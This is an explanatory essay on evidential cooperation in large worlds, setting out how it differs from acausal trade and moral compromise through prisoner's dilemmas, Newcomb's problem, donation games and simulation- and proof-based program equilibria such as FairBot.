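# How evidential cooperation differs from simulation-based acausal trade and moral compromise

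## Three reasons to help an agent you cannot reach

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the idea that an agent should sometimes promote the values of agents too far away to ever meet or repay it, because agents who reason as it does will then probably promote its values where they live. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) introduced the idea as multiverse-wide superrationality. It draws on a dispute in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and a claim from cosmology about how large the world is. In this literature, an agent's value system is whatever it ultimately wants, such as less suffering or as much art as possible, whether or not people would usually call it moral.

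Helping an agent you cannot reach looks irrational at first, because the helper gives something up and no signal from the helper will ever reach the agent who is supposed to help in return. The usual model for this choice is the prisoner's dilemma.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players who each do what is best for themselves end up worse off than if both had done the opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the story of a prosecutor tempting two prisoners to confess.

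The one-shot game is the one that matters for ECL. The players choose once, without talking, and never deal with each other again, so neither can reward or punish the other later. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (Chi and Aldred, 2024) uses a version with two buttons. Pressing "defect" pays $1 to the player who presses it, and pressing "cooperate" pays $2 to the other player. Each player cares only about their own money. In the table, the player's own payoff comes first.

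| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | $2, $2 | $0, $3 |
| Player defects | $3, $0 | $1, $1 |

Defecting earns a player $1 more whatever the other player does, so game theorists call it the dominant choice. Both players see this and defect, so each leaves with $1 when each could have had $2. A game is a prisoner's dilemma if each player does best by defecting alone, second best when both cooperate, third best when both defect, and worst by cooperating alone.

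### Playing against a copy

Now suppose the other player is an exact copy of you, in an identical room and thinking the same thoughts. Decision theorists disagree about whether this changes what you should do.

Someone who follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses by what the act would cause. Pressing a button in one room has no effect in the other, so a causal reasoner treats the chance that the copy cooperates, q, as fixed. Cooperating then yields 2q dollars on average and defecting yields 2q + 1, which is $1 more whatever q is. The causal reasoner can admit that cooperating would be excellent evidence that the copy cooperates, and still defect, because it would not cause the copy to cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls cooperating with a psychological twin "auspicious but not efficacious".

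Someone who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news, counting what it indicates as well as what it causes. Against an exact copy, only two outcomes are possible, $2 each or $1 each, so the EDT player cooperates. The copy doesn't have to be perfect. Let a be the chance that the other player cooperates given that the EDT player cooperates, and b the chance that the other player cooperates given that the EDT player defects. Cooperating is then worth 2a and defecting is worth 3b + (1 − b) = 1 + 2b, so cooperating is better when a − b is greater than 0.5. Chi and Aldred call this kind of link acausal influence, meaning how much more likely another agent is to do something given that I do it, when I cannot affect that agent physically.

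Philosophers more often debate this using Newcomb's problem, which has the same structure. A chooser may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the chooser would take only that one, and otherwise left it empty. Causal reasoners take both boxes, since their choice cannot change what is in the opaque one, while evidential reasoners take only the opaque box. In a survey of professional philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30% favoured taking both and about 20% favoured taking one, and specialists in decision theory leaned further towards both. Oesterheld favours taking one. Much of the case for ECL depends on that view being right, because a causal reasoner gives no weight to correlation as such.

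An updateless reasoner follows the policy that looked best before learning their own position. Against a copy, this again leads to cooperation, because before the game "cooperate" is a policy worth $2 to each player and "defect" is worth $1. Updateless reasoning differs from ordinary evidential reasoning when a player receives unwelcome information. Oesterheld illustrates this with a game for twenty people who think alike. Each cooperator adds $2 to everyone else's payoff, and each defector adds $5 to their own, so each player gets $38 if everyone cooperates and $5 if everyone defects. One participant takes a postcard marked "C" to the post office. The postal worker, whose predictions about this game are almost never wrong, says that 18 of the other 19 will defect.

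An evidential reasoner now changes the card to "D", because the others' choices are almost known and the participant's own choice is no longer evidence about them. But the other participants heard much the same forecast at the counter and changed their cards for the same reason, which made the forecast come true. An updateless participant asks what it would have been best to commit to before anyone reached the counter, and posts the "C". If the others reason that way too, a forecast of mass defection can't cause the defection it predicts.

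Updateless reasoners still have to choose how to work out what would follow from each policy they compare. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* argues that this choice matters (FDT is functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless reasoning). Realistic twins run similar but not identical procedures, and the paper argues that they reliably cooperate only if they use conditional probabilities, as evidential reasoners do. If they instead ask, in a more causal way, what would follow if their own procedure gave a different answer, they may not cooperate.

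### Many agents out of reach

Exact copies in matching rooms don't exist, and Oesterheld thinks the conditions for this sort of reasoning rarely hold between people on Earth, who usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide. ECL therefore also assumes that the world contains a great many agents whom we can neither observe nor affect, and that some of them reason about such choices much as we do. Chi and Aldred list three ways this could be true. Space may extend far beyond the part we can see, perhaps without end. Our universe may be one bubble among many, as the theory of eternal inflation implies. Or the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics may be right, which would mean there is a vast and growing number of parallel branches. Any one of these could be enough. The assumption is weakest if space is large but finite and the other two ideas are false,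 because estimates of how rare intelligent life is vary enormously.

### The suffering reducer and the art lover

A slightly simplified version of an example from Oesterheld can serve as a running case. One agent cares only about reducing suffering. There is little suffering left where she lives, and she can use her remaining resources in one of two ways. She can remove a bit more suffering, a gain of 1 unit by her own values. Or she can help build a flourishing society full of interesting art, which does nothing for her values but is worth 100 units to a distant agent who cares only about art.

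The distant art lover has the opposite problem. His world already has nearly all the art he could want, but that art was made with no regard for the wars, loneliness and blood sports that continue there. He can add a little more art, which is worth 1 unit to him, or relieve some of the suffering, which is worth 100 units to her. Neither will ever learn what the other did.

If both agents help, each value system gains 100 units. If neither does, each gains 1. If only one helps, the helper's value system gains nothing and the other's gains 101. This is a prisoner's dilemma with a much larger gain from cooperation than the money game with the buttons. Unlike that game, it also requires the suffering reducer to care about suffering wherever it occurs, including places she will never see. If she cared only about her own neighbourhood, nothing the art lover did could benefit her.

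### Kindness, correlation and reciprocity

In 2022, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished three possible reasons to help, using a dilemma with higher stakes. Two civilisations glimpse each other through a wormhole and will never meet again. Each sends one person, who must either cooperate or defect. A player who cooperates accepts a 1% risk of death, and a player who defects imposes a 2% risk on the other. So each faces a 1% risk if both cooperate and 2% if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player faces a risk of about 3% and the other faces none.

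The most ordinary reason is kindness. A player may value the other's life for its own sake, or for what the other will go on to do. Let K be the weight a player puts on the other's survival, with 1 meaning as much as on their own. If a player can spare the other a 2% risk by taking a 1% risk, the benefit is worth 2K and the player's own risk counts as 1 against it. Kindness alone is then enough when K exceeds 0.5, without any theory about copies.

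Correlation gives an evidential reasoner the same motive to cooperate as in the game against a copy. Neither player knows at the outset what they will decide, and their deliberations are similar because each has been taken from ordinary life and asked how nice to be to a stranger from another civilisation. Let C be how much more likely one player is to cooperate given that the other does, counting only the increase that comes from similarity in how they decide. Christiano thinks that C is probably above zero but may be extremely small. Players have already seen how others behave in dilemmas of this sort, so their own choice may add little evidence about what the other player will do.

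Reciprocity works even between players who think quite differently, provided that one understands the other well. Suppose the second player cooperates only with people they expect to cooperate. The first player's choice is then correlated with the second player's prediction of it, and that prediction determines what the second player does. Let R be how much more likely the second player is to cooperate if the first does. R can be large only if the second player predicts well and acts on the prediction. Christiano expected this to require far more predictive skill than people had, though not necessarily a full simulation of the first player.

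A simulation matters to a causal reasoner, who otherwise gives R no weight. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, work through the reasoning for Newcomb's problem. If the predictor works by simulating the chooser, the chooser cannot rule out being the simulation. Suppose the chooser thinks the odds are even and, simulated or not, wants the real person to get the money. Taking one box causes the predictor to put in $1,000,000 if the chooser is the simulation, and forgoes $1,000 if the chooser is the real person. On average, taking one box is better by $499,500, so a causal reasoner can choose it on causal grounds. Cooper and colleagues also recognise the same two sources of dependence as Christiano, which are prediction in Newcomb's problem and similarity in the dilemma with a twin.

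The three quantities add up because each multiplies the same benefit. Cooperating in the wormhole game costs the player 1 percentage point of risk. It spares the other player 2 points, which the player values at 2K. It also makes the other's cooperation likelier by C + R, and that cooperation would spare the player 2 points, for an expected gain of 2(C + R). Cooperation is worthwhile when 2K + 2C + 2R is more than 1, or in general when

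K + C + R > cost ÷ benefit.

Here the threshold is 0.5. A player with 0.2 of each should cooperate, although no single reason would have been enough. The rule is only approximate when kindness combines with either of the other reasons, because a kind player also minds the 1% risk that the other player accepts by cooperating. An exact calculation subtracts half of K × (C + R) from the sum. With K at 0.26, C at 0.25 and R at zero, the sum is 0.51, just above the threshold, but the exact figure is about 0.48, which is below it. Christiano also analyses how the reasons act together across many players, where they no longer simply add.

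In the running case, the helper gives up 1 unit and the other agent gains 100, so the threshold falls to 0.01 and the correction for kindness becomes negligible. The suffering reducer is defined as having no kindness towards art, so her K is zero. She should still help if her helping makes the art lover more than one percentage point more likely to help, whether through similarity or prediction. If the increase is two points, she gives up 1 unit and can expect 2 in return. She can calculate this entirely in her own units, because the 100 she hopes for is a reduction in suffering. To act from kindness, she would also need an exchange rate between art and suffering.

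Because the threshold is so low, quite different motives can lead to the same act, which makes ECL easy to mistake for acausal trade, altruism, or a compromise between moral views. In acausal trade, agents who cannot interact help each other because each predicts that the other will help in return. People often picture these agents simulating each other. C and R both enter the sum as a rise in the chance that the other party helps, so the calculation doesn't show whether that rise comes from similarity or prediction. The confusion with altruism or moral compromise arises because a suffering reducer who spends her resources on art looks just like someone who has come to care about art, who suspects that art may matter, or who has struck a bargain with an art lover. She may have done none of these things and still care only about suffering.

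## Evidential cooperation: helping because similar agents choose alike

The suffering reducer in the running case doesn't like art and has no agreement with anyone who does. Proponents of ECL think she should often help build the artistic society anyway. Her choice is evidence about what agents who think like her will choose, and some of those agents can relieve suffering.

### The donation game

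The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made this kind of argument in 1983 and called it superrationality. Oesterheld explains that the "super" refers to inclusiveness, as in "superorganism", not unusual cleverness. The twenty-player game that the postal worker disrupted is Oesterheld's adaptation of one that Hofstadter tried on friends and colleagues. Sending C gives every other player $2, and sending D gives the sender $5.

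As before, each player gets $38 if everyone sends C and $5 if everyone sends D. A lone defector gets $43, which is $38 from the others plus $5, and a lone cooperator gets $0. Whatever the other 19 do, a player earns $5 more by sending D, so twenty causal reasoners all send D and get $5 each.

In the version closer to Hofstadter's, the players learn from the letter that they are all highly rational. A player who believes this can reason that the game has one rational answer and that everyone who works it out will reach the same one. That rules out the $43 and the $0 and leaves a choice between $38 and $5. Hofstadter compared the players to schoolchildren dividing 507 by 13, who work out the answer rather than choose it and all get 39 if they divide correctly.

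Oesterheld prefers to argue from similarity, since no authority can assure us that agents on other planets are rational. Similarity also comes in degrees. Suppose each of the others sends C with probability p if a given player sends C, and q if that player sends D. Sending C is then worth 38p dollars and sending D is worth 38q + 5 dollars, so twenty players need only be moderately alike for C to be better, with p − q above 5/38, or about 0.13. With two players and the same payoffs, even perfect similarity would not be enough, because a player could get at most $2 from the other but gets $5 by sending D.

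A player's choice is evidence only about people who might act for the same reasons. Someone who cooperates for superrational reasons learns nothing about players who reject those reasons, and Oesterheld thinks it would be fruitless to cooperate in this way with 19 people who make fun of superrationality. Players also can't make exceptions of themselves. Oesterheld imagines a player named Dennis who would like everyone to cooperate unless their name is Dennis. The others have no reason to adopt that rule, but they share his wish to be the exception, so if Dennis acts on that wish, he should expect the others to defect for their own sakes too.

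Critics of evidential reasoning object that it would lead people to avoid harmless acts just because those acts are correlated with bad news. In an example that Oesterheld takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, people who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who don't, but only because one gene causes both the habit and the abscesses. Gum itself protects against abscesses, lowering the death rate from 99% to 89% among carriers of the gene and from 11% to 8% among everyone else, so it would be foolish to refuse gum to avoid the bad news.

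Oesterheld has two replies. The first is that a gene and a habit are correlated because one causes the other, whereas two similar reasoners choose alike because the same reasoning leads to the same result. Several decision theories count only the second kind of link. The other reply is that an evidential reasoner can chew gum too. The gene presumably works by giving people an urge to chew, so someone who turns down gum after reading the study and doing the calculation learns nothing about their genes from that choice. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a set of answers to common objections that accompanies Chi and Aldred's introduction, includes the same reply under its usual name, the tickle defence. It is convincing as long as people can tell what is motivating them.

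### How much correlation two agents need

The condition for the game with two buttons is a special case of one that Oesterheld derives for any cost and benefit. Let P(C|C) be the chance that the other agent cooperates if this one does, and P(C|D) the chance that it cooperates if this one defects. A defector saves the cost, so cooperating is better when

P(C|C) × benefit > P(C|D) × benefit + cost,

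which rearranges to

benefit > cost ÷ (P(C|C) − P(C|D)).

The difference in the brackets is the agent's acausal influence on the other. For perfect copies it is 1, so cooperation is worthwhile whenever the benefit is larger than the cost. If the other agent is 80% likely to make the same choice, the difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the benefit must be more than 5/3 times the cost.

In the running case, this gives the threshold of one percentage point found earlier. The suffering reducer is far above it if the art lover is 80% likely to choose as she does. She can then expect 80 units if she helps and 21 if she doesn't. The benefit in this calculation is what the art lover can do for her. It equals what she can do for him, in his own units, only because the two face mirror-image choices.

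### From two agents to a very large number

Our choice is probably only weakly correlated with that of a randomly chosen alien, but Oesterheld argues that weak correlations add up across many agents. Suppose that 99.99% of agents don't correlate with us at all, and that the rest number a billion. If our cooperating makes each of those billion one percentage point more likely to cooperate, we can expect 10 million more cooperators. Some of our help will go to agents who never cooperate, but that doesn't change how many others cooperate when we do.

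A small chance of influencing each of very many agents amounts to near certainty of influencing some of them. Oesterheld compares this to a box of a million balls, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue. The box almost certainly contains quite a few blue balls. This distinguishes the argument from Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff dictates what someone does. However, *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* acknowledges that the argument needs the chances to be at least partly independent. A person who thinks there is a small chance of influencing everyone, and otherwise no chance of influencing anyone, is making a Pascal-like bet. Someone who is almost sure that causal decision theory is correct is in roughly that position.

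People who doubt evidential reasoning may still have some reason to cooperate when many agents are similar to them, unless they are nearly certain that it is wrong. William MacAskill and colleagues argued in 2021 that people who are unsure which decision theory is right should weigh each theory by how much is at stake if it is true. If evidential reasoning is right, a choice that many others mirror matters far more than its direct effects, so even a modest degree of belief in it could determine what someone should do.

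Correlations could also be negative, in which case helping others would be evidence that some agents are less likely to help. Oesterheld thinks this is implausible for most agents. If we learned that one randomly chosen agent had thought about ECL and decided to cooperate, we would raise our estimate of how many others do so, if only slightly. There is also a limit to how much negative correlation a population can contain. If B always does the opposite of A, and C always does the opposite of B, then A and C always do the same.

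Large numbers also make cooperation more expensive. If there are many art lovers who think somewhat like the suffering reducer, there are presumably many other suffering reducers too, and they are likely to follow her choice more closely. When she gives up 1 unit to help art, she should expect more of them to do the same, and each one who does is a loss by her own values. In a large enough world, her own unit hardly counts. Her gain is 100 units for each extra art lover who relieves suffering, and her loss is 1 unit for each extra suffering reducer who turns to art. She should therefore help when

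100 × (number of art lovers × influence on each) > number of suffering reducers × influence on each.

Suppose there are a million of each and her influence on every other suffering reducer is 0.5, meaning that each of them is 50 percentage points more likely to help if she does. The table shows the results for different degrees of influence, leaving out the one unit she gives up herself.

| Influence on each suffering reducer | Influence on each art lover | Expected gain | Expected loss | Should she help? |
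|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 400,000 | 500,000 | No |
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 100,000 | 50,000 | Yes |
| 0.005 | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 5,000 | Yes |

The break-even influence on the art lovers is 0.005, so 0.01 is enough and 0.004 is too little. The last two rows shrink both influences in the first row by the same factor, so the gain and the loss shrink together and the answer stays the same. If the population is large enough, then, the suspicion that all acausal influence is much weaker than ECL's proponents imagine is not on its own an objection to ECL. The case for ECL depends on how the influence on agents with other values compares with the influence on agents who share one's own. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that this comparison probably favors not cooperating.

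The weaker the chooser's influence on other agents, the larger the population must be for sharing to be the better choice. Chi and Aldred give an example with a million agents, of whom 10,000 have the chooser's values. Each agent can keep $1 for its own values or create $3 and spread it evenly over everyone's values. The chooser's influence is 0.002 on each agent with the same values and 0.001 on each of the others. Keeping the dollar brings the chooser's values about $21, and sharing brings them about $30, nearly all of it from agents with other values. If both influences were twenty times smaller, keeping would bring in about $2 and sharing only about $1.55, because the chooser's own dollar would be half of the $2. With a billion times as many agents, that dollar would be too small to matter, and sharing would again bring in more.

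The art lovers have to find cooperation worthwhile too, or they won't take part and the suffering reducer's choice will no longer be evidence that they help. When two groups have very different options, it isn't obvious that any terms would suit both. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* considers two groups of agents. One wants as many paperclips as possible and lives where a paperclip costs $6 to make and a staple costs $1. The other wants staples and lives where both cost $6. The first group can therefore make six staples for each paperclip it gives up, but the second can make only one paperclip for each staple it gives up.

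Suppose first that there is only one agent of each kind and that each has an influence of 0.1 on the other. Each paperclip the first agent gives up creates six staples, but the second agent can expect only a tenth of that, or 0.6 staples, as a result of its own cooperation. The second agent would therefore be justified in giving up at most 0.6 staples to make 0.6 paperclips. The first agent could then expect only 0.06 paperclips in return for the one it gave up, so no terms would suit both.

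Now suppose that there are very large and equal numbers of paperclip makers and staple makers, and that each agent has an influence of 0.2 on its own kind and 0.1 on the other kind. If every staple maker produces 2.5 paperclips for each paperclip that a paperclip maker gives up, the paperclip side gains 0.25 for every 0.2 it loses, and the staple side gains 0.6 for every 0.5 it loses. Any rate between two and three would benefit both sides. Cooperation works in the large world although it failed between two individuals, because each agent now weighs its influence on the other kind against an influence of 0.2 on its own kind, rather than against the certainty of its own sacrifice.

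Finnveden shows that the relative size of the two groups doesn't affect whether some deal exists, as long as one side can vary how much it gives. If there were ten times as many paperclip makers, each staple maker would have to make 20 to 30 paperclips and would receive ten times as many staples in return. The calculation assumes that everyone in a group is in the same situation and that all of this is common knowledge. Finnveden expects cooperation to still work with a reasonable amount of variation and uncertainty, though fair terms would be harder to find.

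### Helping agents who cannot help back

In ordinary cooperation, people help those who can return the favour, or at least those who can affect someone who will. ECL doesn't need any such connection. In Oesterheld's donation ladder, players who think alike are on a long list, and none of them knows their own position. Each chooses between keeping $2 and giving $5 to the next player. No player can repay the one above, even if the game is repeated, so ordinary reciprocity gives them no reason to donate.

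A superrational player can still reason that someone higher up the list is probably facing the same choice with the same ignorance. If the player above is 80% likely to choose as this one does, then, ignoring the small chance of being first on the list, giving has an expected payoff of $4 and keeping has one of $3, made up of the $2 kept and an expected $1 from above. Giving is better when the player's influence on the one above is more than 0.4. It helps that nobody knows their position, since a player who knew they were first would have no reason to give.

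Chi and Aldred describe a smaller case with three agents, here called Alice, Bob and Charlie. Alice can either keep $1 or clap her hands to give Bob $4. Bob can either keep $1 or whir an antenna to give Charlie $5. Charlie can either keep $2 or stamp a wheel to give Alice $7. If they all keep their money, Alice and Bob have $1 each and Charlie has $2. If they all give, Alice gets $7, Bob $4 and Charlie $5.

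Only Charlie can help Alice, and she can do nothing for Charlie in return. But all three know that they make decisions in very similar ways. Alice can think of her choice as one between keeping and giving, and Charlie probably sees the choice the same way, so her clapping is evidence that Charlie will stamp. By the earlier threshold, Alice should give if her influence on Charlie is more than 1/7, Bob if Bob's influence on Alice is more than 1/4, and Charlie if Charlie's influence on Bob is more than 2/5. Charlie's threshold is the highest because Charlie gives up the most relative to what Bob can give in return.

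The suffering reducer could be in Alice's position. Perhaps the worlds that still contain a lot of suffering belong to agents who care about knowledge, whom she can't help, while the agents she can easily help are art lovers with little suffering left to relieve. She should help the art lovers anyway. Oesterheld makes a similar point about power. A civilisation that meets a much weaker one could destroy it and take its resources without risking retaliation from it. But if the stronger civilisation doesn't know how its power compares with that of all the others, destroying its neighbour is evidence that still stronger civilisations treat their neighbours the same way.

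Oesterheld advises cooperators against helping only those who can help back, even though that would waste less. Agents who reason alike would adopt the same restriction, and the cooperator would then lose the help of everyone it can't repay. Oesterheld considers it safe to exclude only agents who don't cooperate superrationally at all, because a cooperator knows it will never be excluded by this rule.

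Pretending to cooperate has no advantage either. It can help in ordinary dealings, where people respond to what they see, but the distant agents in ECL can't see each other's actions. A suffering reducer who makes a show of supporting art while doing as little as possible should expect her counterparts to make a similar show of opposing suffering. She does better to look for whatever most benefits other value systems, because she wants agents like her to do the same for hers.

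Outside such games, choices don't come with labels like "keep" and "give", and agents on different worlds have very different options. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* suggests that cooperators can get around this by making one general commitment to do their best for the combined values of everyone who takes part. This requires that the commitment be an obvious one for many different agents to consider, that they be able to make it, and that their situations be reasonably alike when they decide. The paper is optimistic about all three conditions, but it mentions unpublished work by others arguing that the differences between agents' options are serious enough to make ECL irrelevant. This is one of the harder objections to assess. A commitment general enough for every agent to share gives little guidance on what any of them should do, and agents' choices become less alike as each works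 out more of the details for itself.

### Which agents can take part

ECL has a point only if some agents who reason as we do want different things. Oesterheld argues that agents who reason alike can have different values, because decision theory concerns how to pursue goals, not which goals to have. Twenty sadists playing a donation game for hours of torture instead of dollars would have the same reason to cooperate as anyone else. Among real people, Yudkowsky and the writer Brian Tomasik both think that non-causal considerations matter, but their values differ considerably.

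Agents with some values still can't benefit from this kind of cooperation. Oesterheld lists five conditions.

1. The agent must care about the state of the world, and not only about its own experiences or conduct. If all that matters to someone is never telling a lie, distant agents can do nothing for them. If they would also like there to be less lying in general, distant agents can help.
2. It must care about what happens in places where other cooperators may live.
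3. Other cooperators must be able to work out its values in enough detail to serve them.
4. They must also have the power to serve them. Oesterheld imagines a species that cares only about its own members, who could not exist under our laws of physics. However well we understood these creatures, there would be nothing we could do for them.
5. Cooperation must leave everyone better off than if each had pursued its own values. Suppose a queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples each have a hundred tons of steel, and both can make either product equally well. Every ton that one of them uses for the other is a ton lost to their own goal, so neither has anything to gain.

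Oesterheld expects cases like that of the two monarchs to be rare, because most resources suit some goals better than others and many goals are compatible. The same society can be both happy and virtuous, for example. The first condition excludes fewer people than it might seem to, because even those who live by strict moral rules usually care somewhat about what happens in the world. For ECL to affect what an agent does, the agent must also be able to learn something about other agents' values and to promote them, or to influence later agents who can.

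To meet the third condition, the suffering reducer doesn't need to find a particular art lover or work out how his mind operates. This condition looks hardest to meet because nobody has ever observed a distant agent, but her own deliberation gives her evidence about how similar agents will decide. She still needs a rough idea of which values are common among cooperators, so that her help reaches enough of them. Oesterheld thinks people can make educated guesses about this from how evolution and culture shape values.

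Guesses about distant agents' values may be too crude, however. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, so a future that reflected almost all of them could still be nearly worthless. Without our dislike of boredom, for instance, it might consist of one excellent experience repeated for ever. Oesterheld thinks this overstates the problem, since a boring, happy world is still much better than one full of suffering. A cooperator also has more room for error than someone trying to give a machine one species' values. If distant agents' values vary continuously, a slightly mistaken attempt to help one group will probably help another group with similar values instead. It would help nobody if those values formed small clusters with gaps between them, but Oesterheld suspects that a large enough multiverse fills many of the gaps. On Earth few people combine the morality of the Bible with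 a duty to fast during Ramadan, but that is partly an accident of history, and history will have gone differently elsewhere.

### A compromise among many values

When there are more than two value systems, cooperators have to decide how much each should count. Oesterheld argues that they should all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's values, with weights that give each value system the same expected gain from taking part. Favouring one's own values would waste opportunities. For example, if two agents can each give the other slightly more than they could take for themselves, both do better if both give, but agents who put extra weight on their own values will both take. Once the suffering reducer in the running case had fixed the weights, she would treat a unit of art as she treats a unit of reduced suffering and spend her resources wherever they most increased the weighted sum,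 though she would still not value art for itself. She would do less for a value system she understands poorly, whatever its weight, because she would have few reliable ways to promote it.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein 2023) treats the choice of weights as a bargaining problem, even though the agents never negotiate. Treutlein proves that cooperators must all maximise the same weighted sum to reach an outcome that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. Treutlein argues against setting the weights by putting everyone's values on a standard scale, because that can leave some agents worse off than if they had not cooperated. The Nash bargaining solution instead maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal, though that baseline is hard to define for agents who never meet. Treutlein suggests that this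 solution could serve as a focal point, an answer that separate agents might each choose because it stands out.

The agents in this model don't know who else exists. Each has a type, made up of its values and circumstances, and a belief about how common every other type is. An agent weights its possible gains from another type by how common it thinks that type is, and its losses by how common it thinks its own type is. An agent who is certain that everyone else shares its type therefore has nothing to gain. In one example with two types, where utility grows with the square root of the resources spent, the gains from cooperating are roughly proportional to the square of how common each type thinks the other is. If utility instead grows with the logarithm of resources, returns diminish faster and the gains fall more slowly as that belief shrinks.

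## Acausal trade: helping because the other party predicts you

Through ECL, the suffering reducer can get help only from agents who reason roughly as she does. Acausal trade could bring her help from the art lover even if he reasons nothing like her, as long as he is good at predicting what other agents will do. If he relieves suffering only when he predicts that she will build art, she has a reason to build it.

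### Helping those who would help

The art lover's policy is "I help if I predict that you help". This is like an ordinary sale, in which a baker gives bread to people who pay, and people pay because they won't get the bread otherwise. In acausal trade, the baker never sees the money and has to predict who will pay. The help has to be conditional, because an agent who helps everyone gives a purely self-interested predictor no reason to return the help.

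The prediction doesn't have to be very accurate if the gains are large. Suppose the art lover follows this policy and predicts the suffering reducer's choice correctly with probability r, whatever she chooses. Her helping then raises the probability that he helps by r − (1 − r), or 2r − 1. This exceeds the earlier threshold of one percentage point when r is above 0.505, which is barely better than a coin toss. In the game with two buttons, r would have to be above 0.75.

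She wouldn't gain by planning to keep her resources once he has made his prediction, because a good predictor would have foreseen that plan and kept his resources too. Her position is like that of the chooser in Newcomb's problem, who would like to be predicted to take one box and then take both.

### The endless regress

So far only the art lover has been predicting. If the suffering reducer follows the same policy, she has to predict whether he will help. That depends on what he predicts about her, which depends on what he thinks she predicts about him, and so on without end. The policy also doesn't determine whether they both help or both refuse, since each would have predicted the other correctly in either case.

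Researchers study the regress by replacing the agents with computer programs. In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other player's source code and then cooperates or defects. In the podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld describes the obvious program for the conditional policy, which runs the other program and does whatever it does. When two such programs play each other, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, so neither ever produces an answer.

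Two papers from the 1980s avoided the problem with a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither can do better by switching to another. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named such a pair a program equilibrium. But one extra space in the code makes the programs different, and then both defect. Players could prevent this by agreeing on an exact text beforehand, but agents on different worlds can't talk to each other. Later researchers therefore looked for programs that respond to how the other program behaves, regardless of how it is written.

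### Cooperating outright now and then

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, added one line to fix the obvious program, which simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the result. With a small probability ε, the fixed program instead cooperates without looking at its opponent.

Suppose two of these programs meet and ε is 0.05. Each time a program runs, whether real or simulated, it has a 5% chance of simply cooperating and otherwise simulates the other program. The simulations nest until one program simply cooperates. The program one level up then copies it, and so does every program above that, until the real one cooperates. The average chain contains (1 − ε)/ε = 19 nested simulations, or 20 program runs including the real one.

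A program that always defects does badly against this one. With the payoffs of the button game ($3, $2, $1 and $0), it gets $3 in the 5% of cases where the other program cooperates outright and $1 in the rest. That averages $1.10, compared with $2 for mutual cooperation. A smaller ε reduces the defector's average payoff but makes the chain longer. In the running case, where mutual help is worth 100 units to each side, the gains are so large that even a very short chain would be enough.

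| ε | Nested simulations on average | Constant defector's payoff, button game | Constant defector's payoff, running case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | $2.00 | 51 units |
| 0.05 | 19 | $1.10 | 6 units |
| 0.01 | 99 | $1.02 | 2 units |

Filan objects that the long chains are wasteful, since nearly all the computation is two programs calling each other to no effect. Oesterheld answers that a program could analyse its opponent's code, recognise the pattern and work out the result without running the whole chain.

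Larger groups cause a worse problem. With three players, each program has two others to simulate, so at ε = 0.05 every simulation starts 1.9 more on average, and the process may never finish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by having each program first draw a random number of steps. The program then controls the random numbers given to the programs it simulates so that they act as if they were at earlier steps, which forces the chain of simulations to end. If all the programs can read one shared sequence of random numbers, they can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others could hold that player to. Without a shared sequence, simulation-based programs cannot sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's exact-match programs can.

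### Proving that the other program cooperates

A program can also predict its opponent without running it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz et al., 2014) studies programs that reason about each other using mathematical proofs. The best known, FairBot, searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, including Critch, at first wrongly expected them to defect. They cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic that if a formal system can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. The argument that they cooperate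 has five steps.

1. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy.
2. If there were a proof of P, FairBot would find it and cooperate, which would make P true.
3. Step 2 follows from FairBot's source code, so the formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P.
5. So a proof of P exists, and both programs find it and cooperate.

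The original FairBot needs an unlimited search, because no procedure can decide for every statement whether a proof exists. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that only consider proofs up to a certain length. Two such programs still cooperate if their limits are high enough, even if the limits differ and different people wrote the code. A defector can't exploit them as long as the proof system proves only true statements. Oesterheld's program, by contrast, loses a little to a defector each time it cooperates outright.

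Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with the conditional policy, and which one the players get depends on what the program tries to prove. Suppose it searched for a proof that its opponent defects, defected if it found one, and otherwise cooperated. The same five steps, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", would lead two copies to defect.

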